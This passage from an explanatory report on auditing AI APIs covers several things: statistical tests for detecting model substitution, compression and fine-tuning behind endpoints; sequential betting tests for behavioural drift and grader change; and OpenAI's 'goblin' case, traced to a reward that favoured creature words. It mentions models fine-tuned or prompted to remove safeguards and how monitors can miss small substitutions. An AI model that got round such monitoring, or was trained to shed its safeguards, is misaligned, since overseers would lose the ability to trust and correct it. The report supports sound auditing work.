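Here *x* and *x′* are two replies from the reference, *y* and *y′* are two replies from the endpoint, *k* is the number of positions at which two replies match, and *E* is the average over all such pairs. Suppose the replies are 50 tokens long. Pairs from the reference match at 20 positions on average, pairs from the endpoint match at 22, and mixed pairs match at 15. The squared MMD is then 20 + 22 − 30 = 12. If both sources run the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. A permutation test again supplies the p-value.

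This works well when the provider has replaced the whole model. Gao and colleagues tested swaps among 13 models and detected them with 100% power, except within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% for some pairs. The MMD also indicates the size of a difference. Perplexity's endpoint for Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, though this doesn't show what Perplexity had done.

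Formatting differences can easily distort a position-by-position comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a Hugging Face service that left out the space at the start of every reply from a Mistral model. This shifted every later character by one position, and the MMD test flagged the endpoint every time. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

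Auditors can avoid this problem by asking questions with very short answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used five prompts that each offer a fixed set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. When asked to pick at random, a model persistently chooses some options more often than others, and those options differ between models. The auditor asks each question 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint.

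For each question, a chi-squared test measures how far the counts depart from what a shared distribution would produce and gives a p-value. The auditor combines the five p-values with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest. For example, if one question yields 0.001 and the other four yield 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005. A clear difference on one question is therefore enough to make the combined p-value low, even if the others show no difference.

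Miao and colleagues tested 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, by substituting each one for each of the others. In the hardest of the 240 cases, where Tencent's Hy3 replaced GLM-5.3, the average p-value was still about 0.005. For the four claimed models they studied in more detail, audits of 250 requests were correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 each.

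This test suits a regulator of closed models, because 5,000 short answers from the day of approval could serve as the baseline for years. But the experiment only swapped one named model for another, so the results don't show whether the test would detect light fine-tuning. The test can also flag an unchanged model if its provider has altered the settings.

The auditor can detect small changes from text alone by finding prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the model's top choice, much like "Queens" and "New York City" in the Thinking Machines experiment. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call these prompts border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Because the two tokens are so close, a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model outputs.

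A low temperature helps because it magnifies small differences between token logits. Suppose two tokens have equal logits and fine-tuning raises one of them by 0.05. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51%, and an auditor would need thousands of samples to notice. At temperature 0.01, the same change raises it to more than 99%. If one token already had a clear lead, the change would make no visible difference at low temperature.

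The auditor finds border inputs by trying short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one first token. The baseline is 50 samples for each of five such prompts. Later, the auditor takes three new samples per prompt and calculates the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions.

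When a model originally picked each of two tokens half the time for a prompt, three samples from the unchanged model give an average distance of 0.25 by chance. If the model now always picks the same one, the distance is 0.5. Three samples can't reliably separate these cases, so the auditor averages the distances over the five prompts.

On an extended version of TinyChange, this method reached an AUC of 0.90, with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. Model equality testing reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Border inputs detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

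Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. They excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, which ruled out the expensive flagship models. The method fails if the endpoint hides the model's reasoning, because the auditor can't see the first token.

They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to another model with 14 billion. None of the 37 alarms in the earlier study was confirmed this well, although Together AI had announced the switch.

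### When only some replies come from another model

A provider can send one request in ten to a cheaper model and the rest to the approved one. Researchers call this partial substitution. It isn't always dishonest, since a provider may divert requests when its servers are busy, and Anthropic openly sends blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8. If a fraction *ρ* of the replies comes from the substitute, the endpoint's distribution is a mixture:

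$$P_{\text{endpoint}} = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{approved}} + \rho\,P_{\text{substitute}}$$

If a substitute model supplies a fraction *ρ* of the replies, the total variation distance from the approved model is proportional to *ρ*, and the squared MMD is proportional to *ρ*². At 20% of replies, the squared MMD is only 4% of what it would be after a complete replacement.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the MMD test does fail under these conditions. They mixed replies from a large Llama model with replies from a version of it compressed to 8 bits per weight. When the compressed version supplied 20% of the replies, the test's power fell to about 5%, which was also its false positive rate, so it flagged a cheating provider no more often than an honest one. With smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when the compressed version supplied every reply.

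Other text-based methods were no better at detecting compression. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version of a model, but the classifiers distinguished the compressed version from the original with only about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

If a provider discloses which fallback model it uses, an auditor may want to know how often requests go to that model. Miao and colleagues estimate this by finding the value of *ρ* that makes the observed answers most likely, given the stored answers of both models. In simulations, the estimates became more precise as the number of requests grew. But the method assumes that every request is equally likely to reach the fallback. It would not work for Fable 5, because the classifier is unlikely to block a request to pick a colour.

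### With the approved weights

An auditor with a copy of the approved weights can calculate how likely the approved model was to write each reply. The rank-based uniformity test does this with 100 ordinary user prompts. The auditor sends each prompt to the endpoint once and uses the local copy to generate 100 replies to the same prompt.

At each position in every reply, the local model ranks all the tokens in its vocabulary by probability. The reply's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of its actual tokens. A reply that always uses the most likely token scores 0, and less predictable replies score higher.

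If the endpoint runs the approved model, its reply is one more draw from the same distribution as the 100 local replies, so it's equally likely to land anywhere in their ranking. Over 100 prompts, the positions of the endpoint's replies should be spread evenly. The auditor checks this with a Cramér–von Mises test, which measures how far a set of numbers departs from an even spread.

In its developers' experiments, this test detected compression to 4 bits per weight better than the MMD test for all three models. It also detected hidden system prompts that switched off a model's safeguards. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit compression of the Gemma and Mistral models.

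*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed specifically for partial substitution. The test looks for individual replies that the approved model would be very unlikely to write, so replies that do come from the approved model don't dilute the evidence as they do in an average. Mei, Tian and colleagues work at TokenRhythm Technologies, and their preprint reports results on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it.

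The auditor first calculates how surprising each reply is compared with what the approved model would normally write:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token at position *t*, and $H_t$ is the surprisal expected if the approved model chose that token itself. The variance $\sigma_t^2$ measures how much the surprisal would vary by chance. The standardised surprisal score, *z*, is the reply's excess surprisal in standard deviations.

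In the earlier example, three tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If those odds applied at every position in a 30-token reply, the approved model's replies would have a total surprisal of about 25 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. A reply that used the most likely token 10 times, the second most likely 15 times and the least likely 5 times would have a total of about 37. Its *z* would be about 3.4, which the approved model's replies would rarely reach.

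The expected surprisal depends on the temperature, which the auditor may not know. If the provider uses a lower temperature than the auditor assumed, all its replies will look too predictable. API-TAIL therefore uses temperature alignment, which calculates the scores at 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and selects the one at which they add up to nearly zero.

A small number of replies from another model barely affects the alignment. In one experiment at a true temperature of 0.5, the average estimated temperature was 0.498 for honest endpoints and 0.567 when 10% of the replies came from a substitute model. After alignment, the auditor counts the replies with a *z* above 3. This number is called the tail count because these replies lie in the upper tail of the distribution.

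To decide how many such replies are too many, the auditor has to define what an honest provider might do. Providers choose their own temperature and system prompt, and some penalize repetition. The auditor therefore tests a composite null, the hypothesis that the provider is honest and uses one of many such configurations, and rejects it only if none of them explains the replies. Mei and colleagues used 16 to 19 configurations, depending on the experiment. They simulated honest audits under each, found the tail count that only 5% of those audits exceeded, and set the threshold at the highest of these counts.

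With 200 replies, the thresholds ranged from 5 to 8. Chance alone would put fewer than one honest reply above a *z* of 3, and the thresholds are higher because they allow for legitimate settings. This makes small substitutions harder to detect. If a substitute model writes ten of the 200 replies (5%) and the threshold is 7, the auditor needs at least eight replies in the tail to raise an alarm.

Mei and colleagues measured false alarm rates on 26 honest endpoints, using replies of up to 30 tokens and replies of up to 400. No endpoint's rate exceeded 6.9%. To measure how often the test detects a substitute model, they mixed real replies from substitute models with replies they generated from the approved one.

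When the main substitute wrote 10% of 200 replies, the test's power for Qwen was 33% with short replies and 69% with long ones. For Gemma, it was 89% and 100%. Power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, approved model and reply length. It was highest for substitutes from another model family, which the test detected more than half the time even when they wrote 5% of the replies.

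API-TAIL had zero power in one combination, where the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the approved model, served with long replies from its developer's own platform. Power stayed at or below 7% even with 400 requests and a substitution rate of 25%. When another company served the same substitute, API-TAIL detected 10% substitution 69% of the time. An auditor therefore can't predict the test's power from the identity of the substitute alone.

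### Why the results disagree

When Mei and colleagues applied their composite null to the rank-based uniformity test and model equality testing, neither test detected any of the 10% substitutions in the main experiments with short replies. Both had performed well in their developers' studies, but those studies mostly treated only one exact configuration as acceptable, so detecting any difference from it counted as a success.

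The test's power depends on which settings count as innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test statistic stays below 1 when an honest provider uses the standard settings, can reach 6 when an honest provider applies a repetition penalty, and rises to 3 under a 10% substitution. If only the standard settings count as innocent, the threshold is 1, and the test detects the substitution but also flags the honest provider that uses the penalty. Counting both settings as innocent raises the threshold to 6, so the test misses the substitution.

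Tests that compare whole distributions are especially vulnerable to this, because a penalty or a new temperature changes every reply a little, whereas a 10% substitution leaves 90% of replies unchanged. API-TAIL avoids part of the problem by adjusting for temperature before it counts unusual replies. Without that adjustment, its statistical power fell to zero in three of the four main experiments.

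Gao and colleagues had already used a small composite null, accepting two levels of numerical precision as legitimate and flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both. They noted that this might reduce the test's power. Their null did not cover penalties or system prompts, so differences in these may account for some of the 11 endpoints they flagged.

Mei and colleagues had to adapt both older tests for their comparison, which may have put those tests at a disadvantage. In the main experiment, model equality testing received two replies per prompt from each source instead of the usual ten or so. But in a separate check on Qwen with ten replies per prompt, the test's power was still zero for both substitutes tried, even at a substitution rate of 25%. No independent group has yet repeated these experiments.

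Other evidence confirms that a change in settings can look like a change of model. A test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78% of the time. It flagged the right model 8% of the time after a small change in temperature and 61% of the time after a change in how much the model reasoned before answering. When Mei and colleagues removed penalties from their list of legitimate settings, the false alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5% to 26.9%.

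Even the full list of legitimate setups is incomplete. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. But the list does include some compressed weights, so API-TAIL is a poor choice for an auditor who wants to catch compression.

The regulator therefore has to decide which settings the approval covers before choosing a test. If it covers only the weights, the composite null has to be broad, and small substitutions will be hard to detect. If it also fixes the temperature, penalties and system prompt, there are far fewer legitimate configurations to allow for, and the same number of requests should detect more substitutions. Requiring providers to declare these settings would help even if they could still change them.

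A cooperative provider can offer stronger evidence than any of these tests. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that can certify which code and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that using one reduced total output by less than 3% under heavy load, though they tested only one small model on one processor. The provider has to install this hardware, and the auditor has to trust its manufacturer.

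The table compares the six tests. The annual prices assume hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 rates.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Cost | Smallest change found | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities now and at approval | $0.14 a year for one sample an hour | One step of ordinary fine-tuning | Most endpoints don't return log probabilities; small LoRA changes escape it |
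| Model equality testing | Text from the endpoint and a reference | Less than $1 per audit; $146 a year for one sample per prompt an hour | One round of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | Little power against partial substitution; formatting can cause false alarms |
| Fixed-choice questions | Text from the endpoint and stored answers | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | A swap between models of the same family | Changed settings can cause false alarms |
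| Border inputs | Text at temperature 0, now and at approval | $2.20 a year for a full test every hour | One step of ordinary fine-tuning | Roughly a quarter of endpoints had no usable prompts |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text and the approved weights | 100 requests and 10,000 local replies per audit | 4-bit compression | Misses most 8-bit compression; no power in the composite-null experiments |
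| API-TAIL | Text and the approved weights | Less than $0.16 per audit, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor | 5% of replies from another model family | Missed the previous release of the same model in one setting |

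## Watching one behaviour for change over time

A provider can update a model without changing the behaviour that a rule limits. For example, if an approval allows updates as long as the system doesn't become more toxic, the auditor has to track its toxicity scores over months instead of checking whether the model is still the same. The false positive rate of an ordinary statistical test holds only for a single use, so repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely.

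### The trap of repeated testing

An auditor who tests a model every hour at the 5% level runs 8,760 tests a year. If the model never changes, about 438 of them will still raise an alarm. The probability of at least one false alarm is 71% after the first day.

The auditor could keep the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5% by dividing 5% by the year's 8,760 hourly tests and raising an alarm only if a p-value falls below about 0.0006%. In the chest-pain test, with ten replies on each side, this happens only if all ten old replies contain the advice and all ten new ones leave it out. A model that now left it out half the time would do so in all ten replies about once in 1,024 hours, so the alarm would take around six weeks. Each hourly test uses none of the evidence from earlier hours.

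Reusing earlier replies in each new test makes false alarms more likely, because random variation can cross the alarm threshold after any reply and the auditor stops at the first crossing. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this effect by re-running a z-test, a standard test for a shift in an average, on a rolling window after every observation. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

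### Testing by betting

Testing by betting is a kind of sequential test that accumulates evidence without this inflation. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on each reply before seeing it. The payouts make the game fair or unfavourable as long as the system complies, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often luck alone can make the auditor rich:

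$$P\left(\text{wealth ever reaches } \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

With *α* at 5%, the auditor raises the alarm when wealth reaches 20. A compliant system has at most a 5% chance of triggering this alarm. If the chance were higher, an auditor who stopped at 20 would finish with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, which is impossible because the auditor starts with 1 and the bets don't favour the auditor when the system is compliant. The 5% limit covers the whole period of monitoring, however long it lasts and however often the auditor looks.

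Suppose a rule permits a violation rate of 1%, and the auditor fears that the rate has risen to 4%. A violation is four times as likely at the feared rate, so each one multiplies wealth by 4. A clean reply is slightly less likely at that rate, so each one multiplies wealth by 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × (0.96/0.99), which is exactly 1, and at lower rates it is below 1. Three violations within the first 40 replies are enough to raise an alarm.

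If the true rate is 4%, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

$$0.04 \ln 4 + 0.96 \ln\frac{0.96}{0.99} \approx 0.0259$$

per reply. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so wealth should reach 20 after about 116 replies. The exact average is nearer 135, because wealth only crosses 20 on a violation and the jump usually carries it well past.

The bet tends to lose wealth when the true violation rate is below about 2.2%, because violations are then too rare to make up for the losses on clean replies. It can therefore miss a rate of 2%, which is twice what the rule permits. An auditor who wants to catch smaller rises can divide the starting wealth between bets on several possible violation rates, since the total still has an expected value of at most 1 when the model complies with the rule.

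The multipliers also have to allow for the grader's mistakes. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the grader would flag 1.9% of replies at the permitted rate and 4.6% at the feared one. The correct multipliers are about 2.4 and 0.97, which raises the estimate from 116 replies to 217. If the auditor kept the original multipliers, the odds would favour the auditor even when the provider was compliant, and the 5% limit would no longer hold.

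A separate bet for each group of prompts can reveal a change that an overall average hides. Li monitored five quality scores across six topics. When one score fell mildly in one topic, a single bet on all topics together never detected it, but separate bets did. Thirty bets need a threshold 30 times higher to keep the same overall false positive rate. Because wealth grows exponentially, raising the threshold from 10 to 300, as in that experiment, makes detection take only about 2.5 times as long.

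Betting can also shorten tests for a substituted model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports a betting test on endpoints that took 30% of their replies from another model. The test stopped after an average of 28 queries when the substitute was a different size of the same model, and 68 when it was a different model. Changing only the temperature triggered the test in fewer than 1% of runs.

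### The behavioural shift test

The example with 1% and 4% assumes that the rule names a permitted rate. An approval may instead require that the behaviour not change, even if nobody knows its exact rate. The auditing test of Richter and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, handles this case by betting on the difference between two models.

Let *P* be the distribution of behaviour scores for the approved model and *P′* the distribution for the current one. The hypotheses are

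$$H_0: D(P,P') \le \epsilon \qquad\qquad H_1: D(P,P') > \epsilon$$

where *D* is a distance between distributions and *ε* is the tolerance, the largest change that the auditor will accept. Setting *ε* to 0 forbids any change.

Comparing average scores would not be enough. If one model scores 0.1 on every reply and another scores 0 on nine replies and 1 on the tenth, the averages are equal, but only the second model writes anything very toxic. Richter and colleagues therefore use a small neural network, *φ*, which turns each score into a number between −*q* and *q*, with *q* below one half. The distance is the largest gap in average output that any such network can produce:

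$$D(P,P') = \sup_{\phi}\,\big(E[\phi(b)] - E[\phi(b')]\big)$$

Here *b* is a score from the approved model and *b′* a score from the current one. During the audit, the network learns to give high numbers to scores typical of the approved model and low numbers to scores typical of the current one. Its output determines the betting score, the factor by which wealth changes at step *t*:

$$S_t = \frac{1 + \phi_{t-1}(b_t) - \phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

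The test then runs as follows:

1. Send the next prompt to both models and score both replies.
2. Calculate the betting score with the current network and multiply wealth by it.
3. If wealth has reached 1/*α*, stop and raise the alarm.
4. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and return to the first step.

At zero tolerance, wealth is multiplied by 1.3 if the network outputs 0.2 for the approved model's reply and −0.1 for the current model's, and by 0.7 if the outputs are swapped. The test must apply the network to new scores before training it on them. Otherwise, the network could fit their random variation, and wealth could grow even if the model's behaviour had not changed.

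The denominator, $e^{\epsilon}$, accounts for the tolerance. When the two distributions differ by at most *ε*, the numerator averages at most 1 + *ε*, which never exceeds $e^{\epsilon}$. The average betting score is therefore at most 1, so Ville's inequality applies.

### What the test detected

For the toxicity experiments, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B, on 50,000 unsafe replies to remove their safeguards. They saved ten checkpoints of each model during training and compared each checkpoint with the original model, with *α* at 5% and no tolerance.

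The researchers repeated the test 48 times per checkpoint, using up to 2,000 prompts each time. It detected almost 80% of cases even for the checkpoints closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for more distant ones. Adding random noise to the toxicity scores slowed detection, but it eventually reached the same rates.

To measure false positives, they compared each of the three original models with itself, using different random seeds. The false positive rate stayed below 5% for all three, but this is thin evidence because each model had only 24 runs, so a single false alarm is 4.2%. Their comparison with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard two-sample test, is thin evidence for the same reason. They re-ran that test after every batch of 25 prompts, and it gave false alarms in two of 24 runs for two of the models and in none for the third. The mathematical guarantee is a better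 reason to trust the betting test than these counts.

That guarantee doesn't depend on which model the auditor tests, but the detection rates do. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and detecting a rise in toxicity from a lower starting level may take far more prompts.

A second experiment looked for side effects of harmless-looking training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as mathematics, translation and describing code. Toxicity rose in all five versions. The most toxic version, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, scored worse than one deliberately trained to refuse less. At a strict tolerance, the test flagged all five versions every time.

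The translation experiment compared Llama 3 8B with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, using BLEU as the behaviour function. Aya averaged 0.297 and Llama 3 averaged 0.168, and the test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. Aya translated better, so an alarm shows that behaviour changed but does not show that it got worse.

### Choosing the tolerance

A tolerance of 0.0038 is hard for a regulator to interpret because the units come from a neural network. Richter and colleagues made the number easier to interpret by measuring the distance that a familiar change produces. For toxicity, they changed Llama 3's sampling settings, which gave 0.0038. The distance to the version that refuses less was 0.076, so a tolerance that high would let through a model that an auditor might well want to stop. For translation, they added worked examples to the prompt, which gave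 0.0072.

The reference change must be one that the auditor would accept at full size. With Llama 3 70B, worked examples raised the average BLEU score from 0.079 to 0.121, and the resulting tolerance was 0.0604. With that tolerance, the test found no difference between Llama 3 without the examples and Aya 23 35B, which averaged 0.123, in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts. An auditor who set the tolerance to allow the change in prompting would therefore also have allowed the whole model to be replaced.

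Estimating the distance is also difficult. For two of the three fine-tuned checkpoints that Richter and colleagues examined, the estimate kept rising until they had used the entire dataset. A tolerance estimated from little data may therefore be too small, causing the test to flag changes that the auditor meant to allow. They averaged two estimates, one from a lightly trained network and one from a heavily trained one, and call this a simple heuristic.

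The tolerance is easier to interpret if the behaviour function returns only yes or no. The distance is then 2*q* times the difference between the two violation rates. With *q* close to one half, a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of about one percentage point between the rates.

However, such a tolerance can make the test useless for rare violations. Suppose the violation rate rises from 1% to 4% and the two models' replies are independent. With no tolerance, even the best possible network makes the logarithm of wealth grow by only 0.0098 per prompt, so an alarm takes about 305 prompts. A tolerance of 0.01 subtracts 0.01 from that growth, so wealth tends to shrink and the test will probably miss the rise, even though it is three times as large as the tolerance. An auditor who knows that the approved rate was 1% would do better to build the tolerance into the permitted rate. With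 a permitted rate of 2%, a simple bet on 4% needs about 380 replies to raise an alarm.

No regulator appears to have written a number of this kind into an approval. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) proposes something close, called drift bounds. A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and a larger departure would automatically trigger a new evaluation. The idea is meant for future models that keep learning from their users and, by the paper's own account, nobody has fully developed it. Under any such bound, the auditor should always compare a new version with the approved one, because a series of small changes can each pass a comparison with the previous version and still add up to a large change.

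### A change at an unknown date

The betting test works best if the behaviour has already changed when monitoring begins. While the system complies, the auditor's wealth tends to shrink, and after a later change it must recover those losses before the alarm is raised. In the earlier example, the auditor bets on a rate of 4% against 1%, with 1,000 scored replies a day. If the true rate stays at 1% for 30 days and then rises to 4%, the alarm comes after more than 19,000 further replies, or 19 days. If the rate were 4% from the start, the alarm would come within hours.

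Change-point methods deal with this by continually starting afresh. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954. In its betting form, the auditor tops wealth up to 1 whenever it has fallen below that:

$$M_n = L_n \cdot \max(M_{n-1},\, 1)$$

Here $M_n$ is the wealth after *n* replies and $L_n$ is the multiplier for the latest one, 4 or 0.97 in the example. The related Shiryaev–Roberts method adds a new stake of 1 before every reply:

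$$M_n = L_n \cdot (M_{n-1} + 1)$$

Ville's inequality no longer applies, because the auditor keeps adding money. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves a different guarantee for a broad class of such methods, called e-detectors. After *n* replies the auditor has staked *n* units in total, so the expected wealth on a compliant system is at most *n*. Wealth therefore takes at least 1/*α* replies on average to reach 1/*α*. This average time to a false alarm is called the average run length.

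An auditor who scores 1,000 replies a day and accepts one false alarm a year would set the threshold at 365,000. CUSUM then detects a rise from 1% to 4% within about 480 replies on average, or half a day, no matter how long the system had complied before. With the same threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts is never slower, which is why Shin and colleagues recommend it.

A betting test has at most a 5% chance of ever flagging a compliant provider. An e-detector that runs for long enough may well flag one eventually, and its guarantee only ensures that such false alarms are rare. Its alarm is therefore a good reason to open an investigation, but weaker evidence in a dispute than a betting test's result. Shin and colleagues also describe a compromise, in which the new stakes get smaller so that they never add up to more than 1. This restores the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but detection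 gets slower the later the change comes.

Older versions of CUSUM need a threshold calibrated on unchanged data, and a threshold set on one system may not suit another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) set CUSUM thresholds on GPT-4o mini and applied them to other models, but the main detector did not transfer. Long conversations also had no stable period to use as a baseline, because the models' performance started to decline at the first turn even when the experimenters had changed nothing.

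### When the grader changes

If the auditor uses a language model as the grader, an update to that model can change the scores even when the audited system stays the same. Li proposes checking the grader against an anchor set, a fixed collection of replies that people have already labelled. The grader rescores them at regular intervals, and a second betting test tracks the difference between its scores and the human labels. A change in the audited system can't affect that difference, because the anchor replies stay fixed.

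In the experiments, the grader re-scored one of 200 anchors for every five new items. An alarm from the anchor test counted as a change in the grader if it came before the main test's alarm or up to 300 items after it. Li then gave the grader a stricter scoring prompt. The method attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on replies from AI assistants and in every run on summaries.

The anchors must be re-scored often enough to reveal a change in the grader before the main test raises an alarm. In a simulated grader change with 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 items, the verdict was wrong in 48 of 60 runs on assistant replies because the main test raised its alarm first.

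Li also replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The betting test on the anchors detected the change in 97% of runs on assistant replies and 83% of runs on summaries. Page–Hinkley, a test closely related to CUSUM, detected it in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively, even with 60 unchanged streams for calibration. These results come from a single-author preprint.

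The monitoring itself can also use human labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a limited number of them with another model's verdicts. On a question-answering task, the method's false alarm rate stayed below the 15% target.

### Keeping the baseline

The behavioural shift test sends every prompt to both the approved model and the current one. A company can do this during development, but an outside regulator usually has only the replies it saved at approval.

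The regulator can use stored replies in place of the approved model in the test if it sends the same prompts to the current system and uses each stored reply only once. An audit of 4,000 prompts uses up 4,000 stored replies. Keeping the full text as well as the scores lets the regulator regrade both the old and the new replies if the grader changes later, so the comparison remains fair.

An e-detector may need only a much smaller store. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compare each new text with the same calibration set, a sample from before any change. A classifier learns from the incoming texts what may have changed and scores each new one. The bet's payoff is the difference between that score and the calibration set's average score. If a new text scores 0.8, the calibration set averages 0.5 and the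 auditor stakes half, the multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.15.

The guarantee on the average run length holds only as the calibration set grows without limit, but in the experiments 30 texts were enough to keep false alarms at the intended level. Training the classifier on the calibration set would bias the comparison.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe writes drafts and doctors correct them. They built streams from notes written in the 60 days before and after a known update to the scribe's model. The detectors that learned what to look for were substantially faster than those that tracked a measure fixed in advance. After the update, the drafts were shorter and doctors had to delete redundant text less often. Many of the rheumatologists who used the scribe said its notes had improved.

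## Searching outputs for changes nobody specified

Testing whether a model has changed does not show how it changed, only that it did. Monitoring a specific behaviour works only if the auditor knows which behaviour to monitor. For example, a toxicity monitor would not detect that a chatbot had started talking about goblins.

### The goblin case

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company responded by checking the model's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

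That did not look especially alarming, but staff and users noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI broke the figures down by personality, a setting with which users choose the chatbot's tone. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of replies gives the ratio of the two mention rates:

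$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.34} \approx 78$$

Nerdy replies therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies. OpenAI took this as evidence that a general internet trend didn't explain the mentions, since a trend should have spread more evenly across personalities. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 453% under Cynical, but hardly changed under Professional and Efficient, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem*.

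The system prompt for Nerdy called for playful language, which explained part of the concentration. OpenAI looked for the rest of the explanation in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a reward signal scores the model's outputs and high-scoring kinds of output become more common. It compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

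OpenAI had applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't obviously explain the goblins in responses without that prompt. But during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI concluded that the style had spread from the Nerdy prompt to other settings. Reusing the model's own outputs as training examples can reinforce such a spread. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, as well as suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

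OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction banned mentions of such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

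An outside auditor could have found the rise in the use of "goblin" by counting words, but finding the cause took access to the training data and rewards. Even OpenAI's first check included "goblin" only because one researcher had noticed it, whereas a systematic search would count every word.

### Comparing every word in two periods

The auditor collects replies from two periods, ideally to the same prompts under the same settings, and counts each word or short phrase in both. The auditor then ranks these by how much their counts changed, but the obvious ranking methods work badly.

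*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) demonstrated this with US Senate speeches about abortion. When words were ranked by the difference in their share of each party's speech, "the" and "to" came out near the top, because chance produces the largest absolute differences in common words. Ranking by ratio favoured obscure words instead. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants.

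Their solution was to divide the logarithm of the ratio by its own uncertainty. For a word that makes up a small part of the text, the calculation is approximately

$$\delta = \ln\frac{(y_2+a)/n_2}{(y_1+a)/n_1} \qquad\qquad z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{y_1+a}+\frac{1}{y_2+a}}}$$

Here *δ* is the smoothed log-odds ratio, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the word's counts in the two periods, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the total numbers of words. The small constant *a*, often 0.5, smooths the ratio by preventing an infinite result when a word is missing from one period. The table shows invented counts for two periods of ten million words each.

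| Word | Before | After | Increase | Smoothed ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 500,000 | 502,000 | 2,000 | 1.004 | 2.0 |
| goblin | 20 | 55 | 35 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| zeugma | 0 | 4 | 4 | 9.0 | 1.5 |

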